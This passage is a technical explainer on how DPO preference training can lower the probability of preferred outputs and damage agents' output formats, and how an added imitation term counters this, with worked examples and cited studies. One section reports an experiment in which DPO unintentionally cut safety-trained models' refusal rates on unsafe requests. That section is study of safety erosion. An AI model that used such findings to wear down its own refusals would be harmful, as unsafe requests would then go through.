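The gradients of the opening tag cancel exactly, as those of a whole shared action do, so this pair cannot teach the model the tag or protect it once learned. Updates to other tokens change weights that the tag also depends on, and they could lower its probability from 0.99 to 0.9. The gradients of the two copies would still cancel, so nothing would raise the probability again. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate term for uncertain tokens in JSON records.

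Few format tokens cancel in this way, however, since separately sampled attempts soon differ in their reasoning.

### The same token after different histories

DPO pushes the probability of the closing bracket up after `get_order` and down after `get_product`. If the model could adjust its predictions after each history separately, it would learn to close correct calls and leave wrong ones open. But it uses the same weights for both, so the two pushes largely cancel. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" also notes this conflict.

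What remains can still do harm. Suppose that the network treats the two histories alike, so that any push on a logit has the same effect after both. Write $p^w$ and $p^l$ for the model's next-token probabilities after the preferred and the rejected history, and $e_v$ for a vector that is 1 at the shared token and 0 elsewhere. The combined push on the logits is

$$(e_v - p^w) - (e_v - p^l) = p^l - p^w.$$

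The direct terms for the shared token cancel. If the token was more likely after the preferred history, the remaining update lowers its probability after both histories.

In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) consider two outputs that differ in one token. They prove that training on the comparison makes the differing token in the preferred output more likely and the identical tokens after it less likely, while the probabilities of the tokens before it stay the same.

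A format token's log-probability falls less when the model has learned the format well. At a position with only two possible tokens, if the closing bracket has probability 0.99 after the preferred history and 0.95 after the rejected one, a step of size 1 changes its log-probability by about −0.0008. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the change is −0.16, which is 200 times as large. The same step raises the log-probability of the name `get_order` by 1.2 if `get_order` starts at 0.4 and `get_product` at 0.6. (The printed formula for this gain has a sign reversed.) Eight poorly learned format tokens are therefore enough to lower the probability of the whole preferred action even as the choice of tool improves, whereas it would take 1,500 well-learned ones.

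The proof assumes that the shared tokens are more likely after the preferred history, an assumption Yuan, Zeng and colleagues take from the work on DPO-Positive. This seems reasonable for the words of an explanation, which follow more naturally from a correct start. It is less obvious for a bracket, which may be just as likely after a wrong tool name. If the bracket is more likely after the rejected history, training pushes its probability up.

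Researchers tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. In one dataset the answers were single words, "Positive" or "Negative". Other datasets added the same words after either label, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", which work much like format tokens. DPO raised the probability of the correct answer only in the single-word dataset. With added words the probability fell, and it fell further with more of them. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for the identical words were closely aligned, with some similarities close to 1.

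For a whole pair, the result depends on how much the two gradients overlap. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two outputs' log-probabilities. After a small step, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues show, the changes are approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big),$$

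where $C$ is positive. If the squared lengths are 4 and 9 and the inner product is 5, the preferred output changes by $-C$ and the rejected one by $-4C$. Both become less likely, but the gap between them grows by $3C$. They report that the rejected gradient is often the longer one, which is the case in which both can fall.

Some evidence suggests that penalising the useful parts of rejected outputs does harm. Dutulescu and colleagues reduced the penalty on rejected tokens whose gradients resemble those of preferred outputs, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 209,000 pairs. Its average score over 11 benchmarks was 0.97 points higher than with plain DPO. As they lowered $\beta$, plain DPO deteriorated sharply while their version kept improving. However, their formula gives every rejected token a weight between about 0.27 and 0.73, so it weakens the penalty on all rejected tokens,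 which may explain part of the gain.

### Only the difference counts

Even if the two outputs shared no tokens, the loss would not require the preferred one to become more likely. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training changes the log-probabilities as follows.

| | Before | After | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred output | −20 | −30 | −10 |
| Rejected output | −22 | −62 | −40 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.05 | |

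The margin is now $0.1 \times (-10 + 40) = 3$, and the loss is almost zero. The preferred output is about 22,000 times less likely than before, since $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$. The pair's weight has also dropped from 0.5 to 0.05, so later updates will barely change either output.

*Rethinking DPO* argues that the loss favours lowering the rejected output's probability over raising the preferred one's. If the preferred output has probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, halving the rejected probability widens the margin as much as doubling the preferred one, but the first is a change of 0.05 and the second a change of 0.4. As the rejected probability approaches zero, the loss keeps falling even if the preferred probability also falls, as long as it falls by a smaller factor. The argument exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, because training adjusts logits and not probabilities. If each output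 were a single token, the total push on the logits would be 1.8 for the rejected output and 1.2 for the preferred one.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) adds a theoretical reason to expect the probabilities of both recorded outputs to fall. It shows that one can derive the same DPO loss from an objective that penalises departures from the reference only on the recorded outputs. With $u = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, each recorded output contributes $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,u \log u$ to the KL penalty. This is negative when $u$ is between 0 and 1 and lowest at $u = 1/e \approx 0.37$. In a full KL divergence, positive contributions from other outputs make up for the negative ones. If the penalty covers only the recorded pair, lowering both probabilities from their reference values towards $u = 1/e$ reduces it.

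At the optimum of this restricted objective, every recorded output, including the preferred one, provably has at most 37% of its reference probability. The proof requires some unrecorded output to have at least as high a reward. This condition is easy to satisfy, for example with the same tool call after slightly different reasoning. The proof does not show that training reaches this optimum, since the DPO loss is also consistent with the ordinary objective.

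### How often the preferred output becomes less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the name likelihood displacement to what happens when the average log-probability of the preferred outputs falls along with the loss. They call it benign if the probability moves to outputs that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

They began with the simplest case they could construct, in which a model reads a statement and answers with one token whether it agrees. After a round of imitation training, they trained the model with DPO on a single prompt and recorded the largest fall in the preferred token's probability. The table gives averages over ten prompts. An underscore marks a leading space.

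| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | _Yes, _yes | |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | _No | Yes, _Yes, _yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | _Yes, _yes | |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, _No | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes, _yes, _Yes | |
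| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, _Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

Some cases of "benign" displacement are also a problem for agents, because they can break the output format while preserving the meaning. In the fifth row, Llama 3 still agrees with the statement, but it has nearly stopped writing the exact token it was trained to prefer. A person reading the answer would not care about a lower-case letter or an extra space, but a harness that accepts only `Yes` would report a parse failure.

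These results count against some earlier explanations. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues linked the fall to imitation before DPO, but Razin and colleagues found similar falls in base models without it. Displacement also does not require many examples or long outputs. Kim and colleagues found that a single update on a single pair works as intended, and they suspect that displacement occurs in larger datasets because updates on one output also affect similar ones. The two findings are compatible, because one step on a pair can work as intended even if many steps on it do not.

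Razin and colleagues attribute the falls to the model's internal vectors. The model represents the text so far as a hidden vector and compares it with a vector for each possible next token. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" shifts the hidden vector along the difference between their two token vectors. If these are similar, subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they have in common, and the shift can make a third token more likely even if it has little to do with "No".

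For longer outputs they propose a similarity score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden vectors over all tokens of the preferred and the rejected output. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2,$$

and a higher value predicts a larger fall. They tested it on groups of 512 chat examples at five levels of the score. Its ranking matched the severity of displacement in every model, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred outputs became more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one output into the other, did not predict displacement. But chat datasets probably contain few pairs as similar as two tool calls that differ in one name, so this result may not carry over to agents.

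The score also depends on length. If every hidden vector were the same vector $h$, a preferred output of $n_w$ tokens and a rejected output of $n_l$ tokens would score $n_w(n_l - n_w)\|h\|^2$, which is positive whenever the rejected output is longer. In Razin and colleagues' data, high-scoring pairs tended to have longer rejected outputs. Failed agent runs are often long because they repeat actions. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that training collapsed when they paired one preferred turn with three rejected ones.

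Their largest experiment used two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. They sampled two replies to each request and marked refusals as preferred. For more than 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals, so a separate reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B, with similar falls on test requests. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall.

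The experiment shows that DPO can erode a property that the comparison does not test, but not that it always does, or in which direction such a property will move. When both replies in a pair were refusals, training on the difference between them lowered the refusal rate. Training on two valid tool calls might damage validity in the same way. But the refusal rate also fell when neither reply was a refusal. If DPO simply suppressed whatever both replies share, the rate should have risen in that case.

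Displacement is also often harmless. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved many chat models despite it. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for multiple tests. Some of those variants probably prevent displacement, and if so, preventing it did not help much in general. But results are worse where few outputs are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* lists several studies in which DPO reduced performance in mathematics and reasoning, and suggests that displacement does more harm there because only a few answers are correct. Similarly, few outputs satisfy a strict format.

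### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe a "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that explains where the probability removed from a token goes. Training against a token lowers its logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability. The most likely remaining token gains the most, and less likely ones can lose probability even though their logits have risen.

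Suppose the harness requires a tag before each call, but the model tends to start with a code fence, the row of backticks that marks code in chat replies. The fence has probability 0.6, the tag 0.3, and a third marker, which appears in the rejected action, 0.1. One downward push of size 1 on the third marker gives these results.

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence | 0.60 | 0.71 |
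| Required tag | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Rejected marker | 0.10 | 0.03 |

An update to a different token has made the required tag less likely. If the tag had started at 0.6 and the fence at 0.3, the same update would have raised the tag to 0.71. On its own, the squeezing effect strengthens a format the model has mostly learned and weakens one it has not.

The effect is stronger when the rejected token is already unlikely. If the marker starts at 0.01, with the fence at 0.66 and the tag at 0.33, the same push lowers the tag by nearly 0.07 instead of 0.04, while the marker can lose at most 0.01. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why DPO tends to work better when the rejected outputs come from the model itself, since a model's own samples are usually fairly likely. In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille go further. They sample four actions and use the most probable wrong one as the rejected output.

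To test their account, Ren and Sutherland trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 chat examples and tracked many kinds of reply during DPO. Preferred replies, rejected replies and paraphrases of both all became less likely, while the margin grew. But when they added up the log-probabilities of the most likely token at each position in the preferred replies, the total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, or passes through the data. Imitation raised the log-probability of the preferred replies themselves by less, from −130 to −90.

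Eight epochs of DPO is far more than most engineers would use, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect, but it does show what prolonged training can lead to. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a longer account of this work, includes a reply from a model after long DPO training that repeatedly thanks the user for using it. An agent stuck in such a loop would not produce a tool call.

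A later analysis, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), also identifies the downward updates on rejected outputs as the cause. Dropping these updates is not an obvious fix, though, because *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that they may contribute to DPO's advantage over imitation on unfamiliar inputs.

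Ren and Sutherland instead train the model to imitate both the chosen and rejected outputs before DPO, which makes the rejected ones more likely when DPO begins. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with the ordinary version before DPO and 69% after four epochs of it. With Claude as the judge, it won 47% and 60%. For an agent, this could also give the model twice as many examples of the format, but only if the rejected actions are well formed, since the model would otherwise be trained to imitate their errors.

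### When the two sides differ in style

The preferred and rejected trajectories have had the same format so far, but their formats often differ because an expert produces the preferred one and the model in training produces the rejected one. The expert might put a space after every colon, list the arguments in a different order or write shorter reasoning.

Chen and Yuille describe this by splitting an action's log-probability into a score $G$ for the decision $u$ and a score $H$ for the way the text expresses it under a given format $\phi$. Apart from a remainder, the difference between the two actions is then

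$$\underbrace{G(u^+) - G(u^-)}_{\text{decision}} + \underbrace{H(\phi, u^+) - H(\phi, u^-)}_{\text{form}}.$$

The DPO loss depends only on the total, so the model can reduce it by learning either part. Suppose the expert's action contains twenty stylistic tokens, and training raises the log-probability of each by 1. At $\beta = 0.1$ the margin reaches 2 and the loss falls to 0.13, although the model has learned nothing about which tool to call. The weight on the pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, so any later learning about the decision from this pair is about a quarter as strong.

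This effect is useful if the expert's style matches the format the harness requires, because the comparison then teaches that format. If the style is incidental, the model learns details such as spacing instead of better decisions. Chen and Yuille write both actions of a pair in the same format and vary that format from one update to the next, so that no style consistently goes with the better decision.

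### Small losses over many actions

In a chat, a slightly damaged format causes an occasional untidy reply. In an agent's run, every action has to parse, so if each action's chance of parsing drops by a few percentage points, most runs of twenty actions will fail. This again assumes that parsing failures are independent.

| Chance that one action parses | Chance that all 20 parse |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82% |
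| 95% | 36% |
| 90% | 12% |

The same multiplication applies within each action. If an action has 30 format tokens and the model gets each right with probability 0.999, the action parses 97% of the time, and a run of twenty actions has no parse failures 55% of the time. If the probability per token falls to 0.998, the run has no parse failures 30% of the time.

The slip would be very hard to notice in a training log. It lowers the trajectory's log-probability by only 0.6 over all 600 format tokens, while displacement can lower it by ten or more without harming the format. An engineer has to generate actions and count parse failures to tell the two apart.

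The calculation is pessimistic in several ways. Errors tend to cluster. If 5% of tasks trigger the same mistake every time and the rest never do, 95% of runs are clean, not 36%. A small drop in the correct token's probability also doesn't affect an agent that always picks the most likely token, as long as the correct token still ranks first. Many harnesses return an error message and let the agent try again. At 95% per action, twenty valid actions then take about 21 attempts on average, which matters little unless the agent is close to its step limit or repeats the same error.

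### When comparison does teach the format

Comparison can teach a format if malformed output reliably appears on the rejected side. If the chosen action ends with two closing braces and the rejected action with only one, the missing brace is a difference between them, so training acts on it as strongly as it did on the tool name in the earlier example.

The Bradley-Terry model determines how reliable the pattern has to be. If the valid side is preferred in a share $q$ of the pairs in which exactly one side is malformed, and the sides do not otherwise differ systematically, the implied reward gap is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The table shows the ideal optimum for a reference policy that writes valid actions 1% of the time, with $\beta = 0.1$.

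| Valid side preferred | Reward gap | Valid actions at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 7% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 37% |
| 80% | 1.39 | over 99.9% |

Pairs of whole trajectories may provide little training signal about format. Their labels depend on the final outcome, and a parse failure that wastes only one step may hardly change it. In that case, malformed actions appear in preferred trajectories almost as often as in rejected ones. A harness that lets the agent recover from errors therefore makes the agent more robust but weakens the signal about format. An engineer can strengthen the signal by labelling individual actions and always rejecting those that do not parse.

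The choice of rejected actions also matters. Chen and Yuille show that if these are random samples from the reference policy, the first DPO update points, on average, in the same direction as imitating the expert. The average update to the logits of whole actions is proportional to the expert's distribution minus the reference's, so it lowers the logits of actions that the reference produces more often than the expert does, including malformed ones. In practice, they discard samples they cannot parse, which removes this push against malformed actions.

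Adding artificial errors to the rejected side is riskier than using the model's own errors. A model that nearly always closes its brackets gives very low probability to an action with a missing bracket, and the squeezing effect is strongest when training pushes down unlikely tokens. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that also process images, likewise finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected output is an "easy negative", one the model can already distinguish from the preferred output. If the correct token is already the most likely one, most of the displaced probability goes to it, and the format may even improve. If the model has not learned the format, the probability may go to a different malformed action, which training would also have to reject.

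## The imitation term: forms, weights and effects

Training on comparisons alone does not reliably teach or preserve the output format, so most recipes also train the model to imitate good trajectories before preference training, during it, or both.

### Before preference training or during it

An imitation warm-up is a separate stage that ends before the first preference update. It produces the policy that preference training starts from, which is usually also the reference policy. If DPO makes valid actions less likely, no term in the loss raises their probability again.

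An imitation term is part of the loss throughout preference training, so every update also trains the model directly on the preferred actions. With enough updates, the model could learn the format from scratch this way. But many methods sample their rejected actions from the model itself, and a model that cannot yet write readable actions produces few useful pairs.

Chen and Yuille use both a warm-up and an imitation term. The warm-up is meant to make the model's output valid and familiarise it with the expert's actions. The imitation term, which they call an anchor, is meant to keep the probability of the expert's action from falling while the preference loss lowers the probability of a wrong action.

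### The combined loss and the training loop

With weight $\lambda$ on the imitation term, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(a^w_t \mid s^w_t)\right].$$

NLL (negative log-likelihood) is the ordinary imitation loss, applied only to the preferred trajectory. The divisor $n$ is 1 if the software sums the loss over tokens, or the number of tokens the agent wrote if it averages. Some papers write $\alpha$ for the weight.

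For an agent, training typically goes like this:

1. Train the model to imitate good trajectories and freeze a copy as the reference policy.
2. Collect attempts at each task, score them and form preference pairs.
3. Compute the reference policy's log-probability of each trajectory, counting only the agent's own tokens, and store it.
4. For each batch of pairs, compute the same log-probabilities under the current model, then the margin and the DPO loss.
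5. Take the preferred trajectory's log-probability from step 4, reverse its sign, divide by $n$ and multiply by $\lambda$. Add the result to the DPO loss and update the weights.
6. Generate fresh actions and count parse failures. If the recipe has several rounds, return to step 2 with the new model.

The term costs almost no extra computation, because step 4 has already produced the number it needs.

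The imitation term changes which policies have a low loss. In the earlier example with a 1% reference, three policies had the same DPO loss but gave the right call probabilities of 0.64%, 63.8% and 0.064%. Their imitation losses are 5.1, 0.4 and 7.4, so the combined loss is lowest for the second policy, which has learned the format.

The imitation term also penalises a fall in the preferred output's probability, though not always enough to prevent one. In another earlier example, the preferred output's log-probability fell from −20 to −30 and the rejected one's from −22 to −62, while the DPO loss dropped from 0.69 to 0.05. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and a summed term, the combined loss rises from 4.69 to 6.05, which discourages this change. If the preferred output has 20 tokens and the software averages the term over them, the combined loss still falls, from 0.89 to 0.35.

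### What the term adds to an update

The gradient of the combined loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta) + \tfrac{\lambda}{n}\big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_w) - \beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_l)\Big],$$

where $\log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the summed log-probability of a trajectory's actions. The DPO push on a preferred token, $\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)$, fades as the margin grows. The imitation push, $\lambda/n$, does not depend on the margin. The table compares them for $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and a preferred trajectory of 500 tokens.

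| Margin | DPO push | Imitation push, summed | Imitation push, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.2 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.0007 | 0.2 | 0.0004 |

A summed imitation term is stronger than the DPO term from the first update onward, whereas an averaged one becomes stronger only once the margin reaches about 5.5.

These numbers multiply the gradient of each token's log-probability, so the imitation term pushes harder on a format token if the token becomes less likely.

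The imitation term differs from DPO on format tokens mainly because it has no rejected side to cancel it. It raises the probability of the shared opening tag, which DPO leaves alone, and of the closing bracket, where DPO's pushes after `get_order` and after `get_product` largely cancel.

Suppose again that the network treats these two histories alike, and that the bracket has probability 0.6 after the preferred one and 0.4 after the rejected one. At a margin of zero, DPO changes the bracket's logit by $0.05 \times (0.4 - 0.6) = -0.01$ for a step of size 1. The summed imitation term adds $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$, which more than offsets the fall. The averaged term adds only 0.00016, so the bracket keeps losing probability until the margin reaches about 4.8. This is close to the worst case, because real networks distinguish the two histories to some extent.

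### Summing or averaging over tokens

The same $\lambda$ can therefore have very different effects in different software. NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL*, a guide to an open-source training library, documents a weight for each loss and a separate switch for averaging each loss over tokens. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and 500 tokens, the four combinations of switch settings give these pushes at a margin of zero.

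| DPO loss | Imitation term | DPO push | Imitation push | Imitation push relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| summed | summed | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4 times |
| summed | averaged | 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.008 times |
| averaged | summed | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 2,000 times |
| averaged | averaged | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 4 times |

Common optimisers rescale the gradient as a whole, so this ratio matters more than the absolute sizes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to request the combination in TRL, Hugging Face's library, by listing two losses, "sigmoid" for DPO and "sft" for imitation, each with weight 1.0. The same weights may give a very different balance in another library.

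Averaging also makes each token's weight depend on trajectory length. With $\lambda = 1$, each token has a weight of 0.005 in a reply of 200 tokens but only 0.0005 in a trajectory of 2,000. The averaged term is therefore weakest per token in long trajectories, where small chances of a format error add up over the most actions.

### The experiment that made the term popular

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) made the combination well known. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to solve reasoning problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem, and the researchers paired solutions that had the right final answer, as preferred outputs, with solutions that had a wrong one, as rejected outputs. This gave ten pairs per problem and 55,000 to 60,000 in total. The imitation term averages over tokens. The researchers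 tried weights from 0.25 to 2 for it and settled on 1, with $\beta = 0.1$.

The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly after one round. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Imitation of preferred solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
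| DPO after imitation of preferred solutions | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the imitation term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

On GSM8K, the imitation term raised the score by 11.3 points, and a warm-up on the same solutions did not replace it. Adding the warm-up to the combined loss left the score at 73.1. But the starting model was a chat model that could already follow instructions about output, so the experiment does not show that an agent can skip the warm-up when its format is new to it.

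The benefit varied a lot between benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, adding the imitation term improved DPO by only one or two points. On MATH, plain DPO was no better than no training, and the combined loss beat imitation alone by less than a point, so imitation probably accounts for most of the gain there.

The log-probabilities help explain the GSM8K result. Under plain DPO, the preferred solutions became less likely, especially after a warm-up. Imitation alone raised the likelihood of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the preferred ones, because the two share so much text. Only the combined loss made the preferred solutions more likely and the rejected ones less likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* similarly says that DPO teaches a model to tell good reasoning from bad, but not necessarily to produce good reasoning.

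Some of the gain may also come from better formatting. The prompt required the model to introduce its result with the words "Final answer", and grading compared that result with the correct one, so a sound solution could count as wrong if its answer was badly labelled. For MATH, the prompt included four worked examples so that the model would format its answers properly. The accuracy figures do not separate formatting errors from reasoning errors.

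Three more rounds, each with new pairs and the previous round's model as the reference, raised the GSM8K score to 78.0, 81.1 and 81.6. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8, so most of the improvement came from updating the model between rounds.

In the experiments by Pang and colleagues, the model itself wrote most of the preferred and rejected solutions, so both already had a reasonably high probability. The researchers do not know whether the imitation term is necessary when the outputs come from another source, such as an expert who supplies an agent's preferred trajectories.

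### The term as a guard against over-optimisation

A month later, *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gave the term a theoretical justification. Over-optimisation can occur because the recorded pairs give little information about other outputs, so training can shift probability to outputs that score well under the learned reward but are not good.

Their simplest example has three outputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the only recorded comparison prefers *a* to *b*. The DPO loss approaches its minimum as the probability of *b* goes to zero, whatever happens to *a*. A policy that splits its choices equally between *a* and *c* is therefore a valid solution, although *c* is the worst output and, for an agent, could be an action that does not parse. With the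 imitation term, the only solution is to choose *a* every time.

The general argument starts from a cautious objective. Imagine an opponent who chooses the reward function. It has to fit the recorded preferences reasonably well, but within that limit the opponent makes the policy look as bad as possible compared with some baseline outputs, whose distribution is $\mu$. The best policy against this opponent solves

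$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r) + \eta\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the data and $\eta$ sets how much the opponent cares about making the policy look bad.

Under mild conditions one can swap the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward, the best policy is then the familiar closed form, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ equals $\beta \log Z$. Writing the reward as $\beta\rho_\pi + \beta\log Z$, as in the derivation of DPO, makes $\beta\log Z$ cancel against the same constant in $\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]$. What remains, apart from a constant, is

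$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\log \pi].$$

If the baseline outputs are the preferred ones, this is the DPO loss plus a summed imitation term with $\lambda = \eta\beta$. The imitation term therefore results from caution about an uncertain reward.

Liu, Lu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy whose outputs the data cover well. Their bound on the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many. The proof treats each output as a single choice and does not cover averaging over tokens. In experiments with two 7-billion-parameter chat models, adding the imitation term gave better results than plain DPO on two chat benchmarks.

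Adjusting $\beta$ cannot replace the imitation term, because for a given pair $\beta$ only changes the size of the DPO gradient, whereas the imitation term changes its direction.

### Llama 3 and later models

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's engineers added the imitation term with a weight of 0.2 to keep the output in the desired format and to stop the preferred replies from losing probability. They also excluded format tokens (the headers that open a turn and the markers that end it) from the DPO loss in both the preferred and rejected replies. With these tokens included, the model sometimes repeated text at the end of a reply or stopped abruptly. The engineers suspected this happened because the loss was trying to raise and lower the probability of the same tokens at once.

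Masking removes the conflicting pushes, and imitation can raise a token's probability after it has fallen, which masking does not do. Llama 3 used both, so its results don't show how much each contributed. If its engineers averaged the imitation term over tokens, as Pang and colleagues did, the imitation push in a 500-token reply was less than 1% of the initial DPO push, and much of the benefit may have come from masking.

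Other developers adopted similar recipes. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes the same weight of 0.2 and masking of end markers, and calls the imitation term crucial for performance. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) presents an 8-billion-parameter model that grades other models' answers by writing a critique and then a judgement. Its developers tried weights of 0.5 and 1 and chose 1. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes using the term to keep good replies from losing probability, but still adding a separate phase of preference training for formatting errors.

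### Recipes for whole trajectories

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the combined loss to agents that must gather information over several turns. Its method, PAPRIKA, trains a model on ten kinds of task, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship and customer service. The model attempts each task many times with settings that encourage variety. The preferred trajectory is the one that succeeds in the fewest turns, and the rejected one is chosen at random from those that failed or took much longer.

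The DPO part is the plain trajectory loss on action tokens. The imitation part averages its loss over all action tokens in the preferred trajectory and has a weight of 1. Tajwar and colleagues added it because DPO can lower the probability of preferred trajectories, and they took the weight from Pang and colleagues. But a twenty-turn game may contain far more text than the solution to a school maths problem, so each token can count for much less at the same weight.

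Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, use the loss to make agents more efficient. Their agent has 30 billion parameters and answers questions about images by searching the web. A language model marks which steps of a recorded trajectory contributed to the final answer, and a program uses these marks to remove or merge steps. The shortened trajectory is then preferred over the original in training. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\lambda$ to 0.5, except for pairs in which the program only removed dead ends, where they set $\lambda$ to 0.7.

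The starting model, trained to imitate the original trajectories, used about 24 messages per question and answered 48.4% correctly. Preference training on five kinds of shortened trajectory cut the number of messages roughly in half, with accuracies between 46.1% and 48.9%. Results varied more on the separate benchmarks, where accuracy rose by 1.5 to 3.3 points on a set of very hard questions but fell by 4.1 to 11.1 points on a search benchmark.

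A sixth run diverged even though it used the imitation term. In its pairs, a language model had deleted steps without checking which later steps depended on them. When Chen and colleagues started from a model that had already imitated these shortened trajectories, training on the same pairs did not diverge and raised accuracy by 1.6 points. This earlier imitation probably helped by bringing the model closer to the preferred trajectories before preference training began.

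The imitation term can also matter where there is no text format to protect. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robots, whose actions are numbers, to avoid unsafe behaviour such as moving too fast. The starting policy earns high rewards but often breaks the safety limit. For each state in a recorded trajectory, the current policy proposes an alternative action. DPO raises the probability of the recorded action relative to the proposed one if the trajectory is safe, and lowers it if the trajectory is unsafe. The imitation term applies only to recorded actions from safe trajectories.

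On seven tasks from one benchmark, the trained policies always met the safety limit, but their rewards fell on six. Without the imitation term, the policy became even safer, but its reward dropped sharply within the first 10,000 training steps. One reason may be noise in the comparisons, since the proposed action is not always worse than the recorded safe one. Another is that a deteriorating policy proposes worse actions, so it learns less from the next comparisons. Verma and colleagues argue that the imitation term prevents this by keeping the policy close to actions known to work. The result supports using the term as a general stabiliser, but it is not evidence about parse failures.

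### Why the two gradients agree at the start

Chen and Yuille show that the first DPO update agrees on average with imitation if the rejected actions are random samples from the reference policy. Their proof treats every possible action in a state as a single choice with its own logit. Let $q$ be the expert's distribution over actions.

All margins are zero at the start, so the factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ is one half. For a preferred action $a^+$ and a rejected action $a^-$, DPO pushes the logits by $\frac{\beta}{2}(e_{a^+} - e_{a^-})$, where $e_a$ is 1 at action $a$ and 0 elsewhere. Averaging over pairs turns this into $\frac{\beta}{2}(q - \pi_{\text{ref}})$. The imitation push is $\lambda(e_{a^+} - \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages to $\lambda(q - \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Together they give

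$$\Big(\lambda + \frac{\beta}{2}\Big)\big(q - \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

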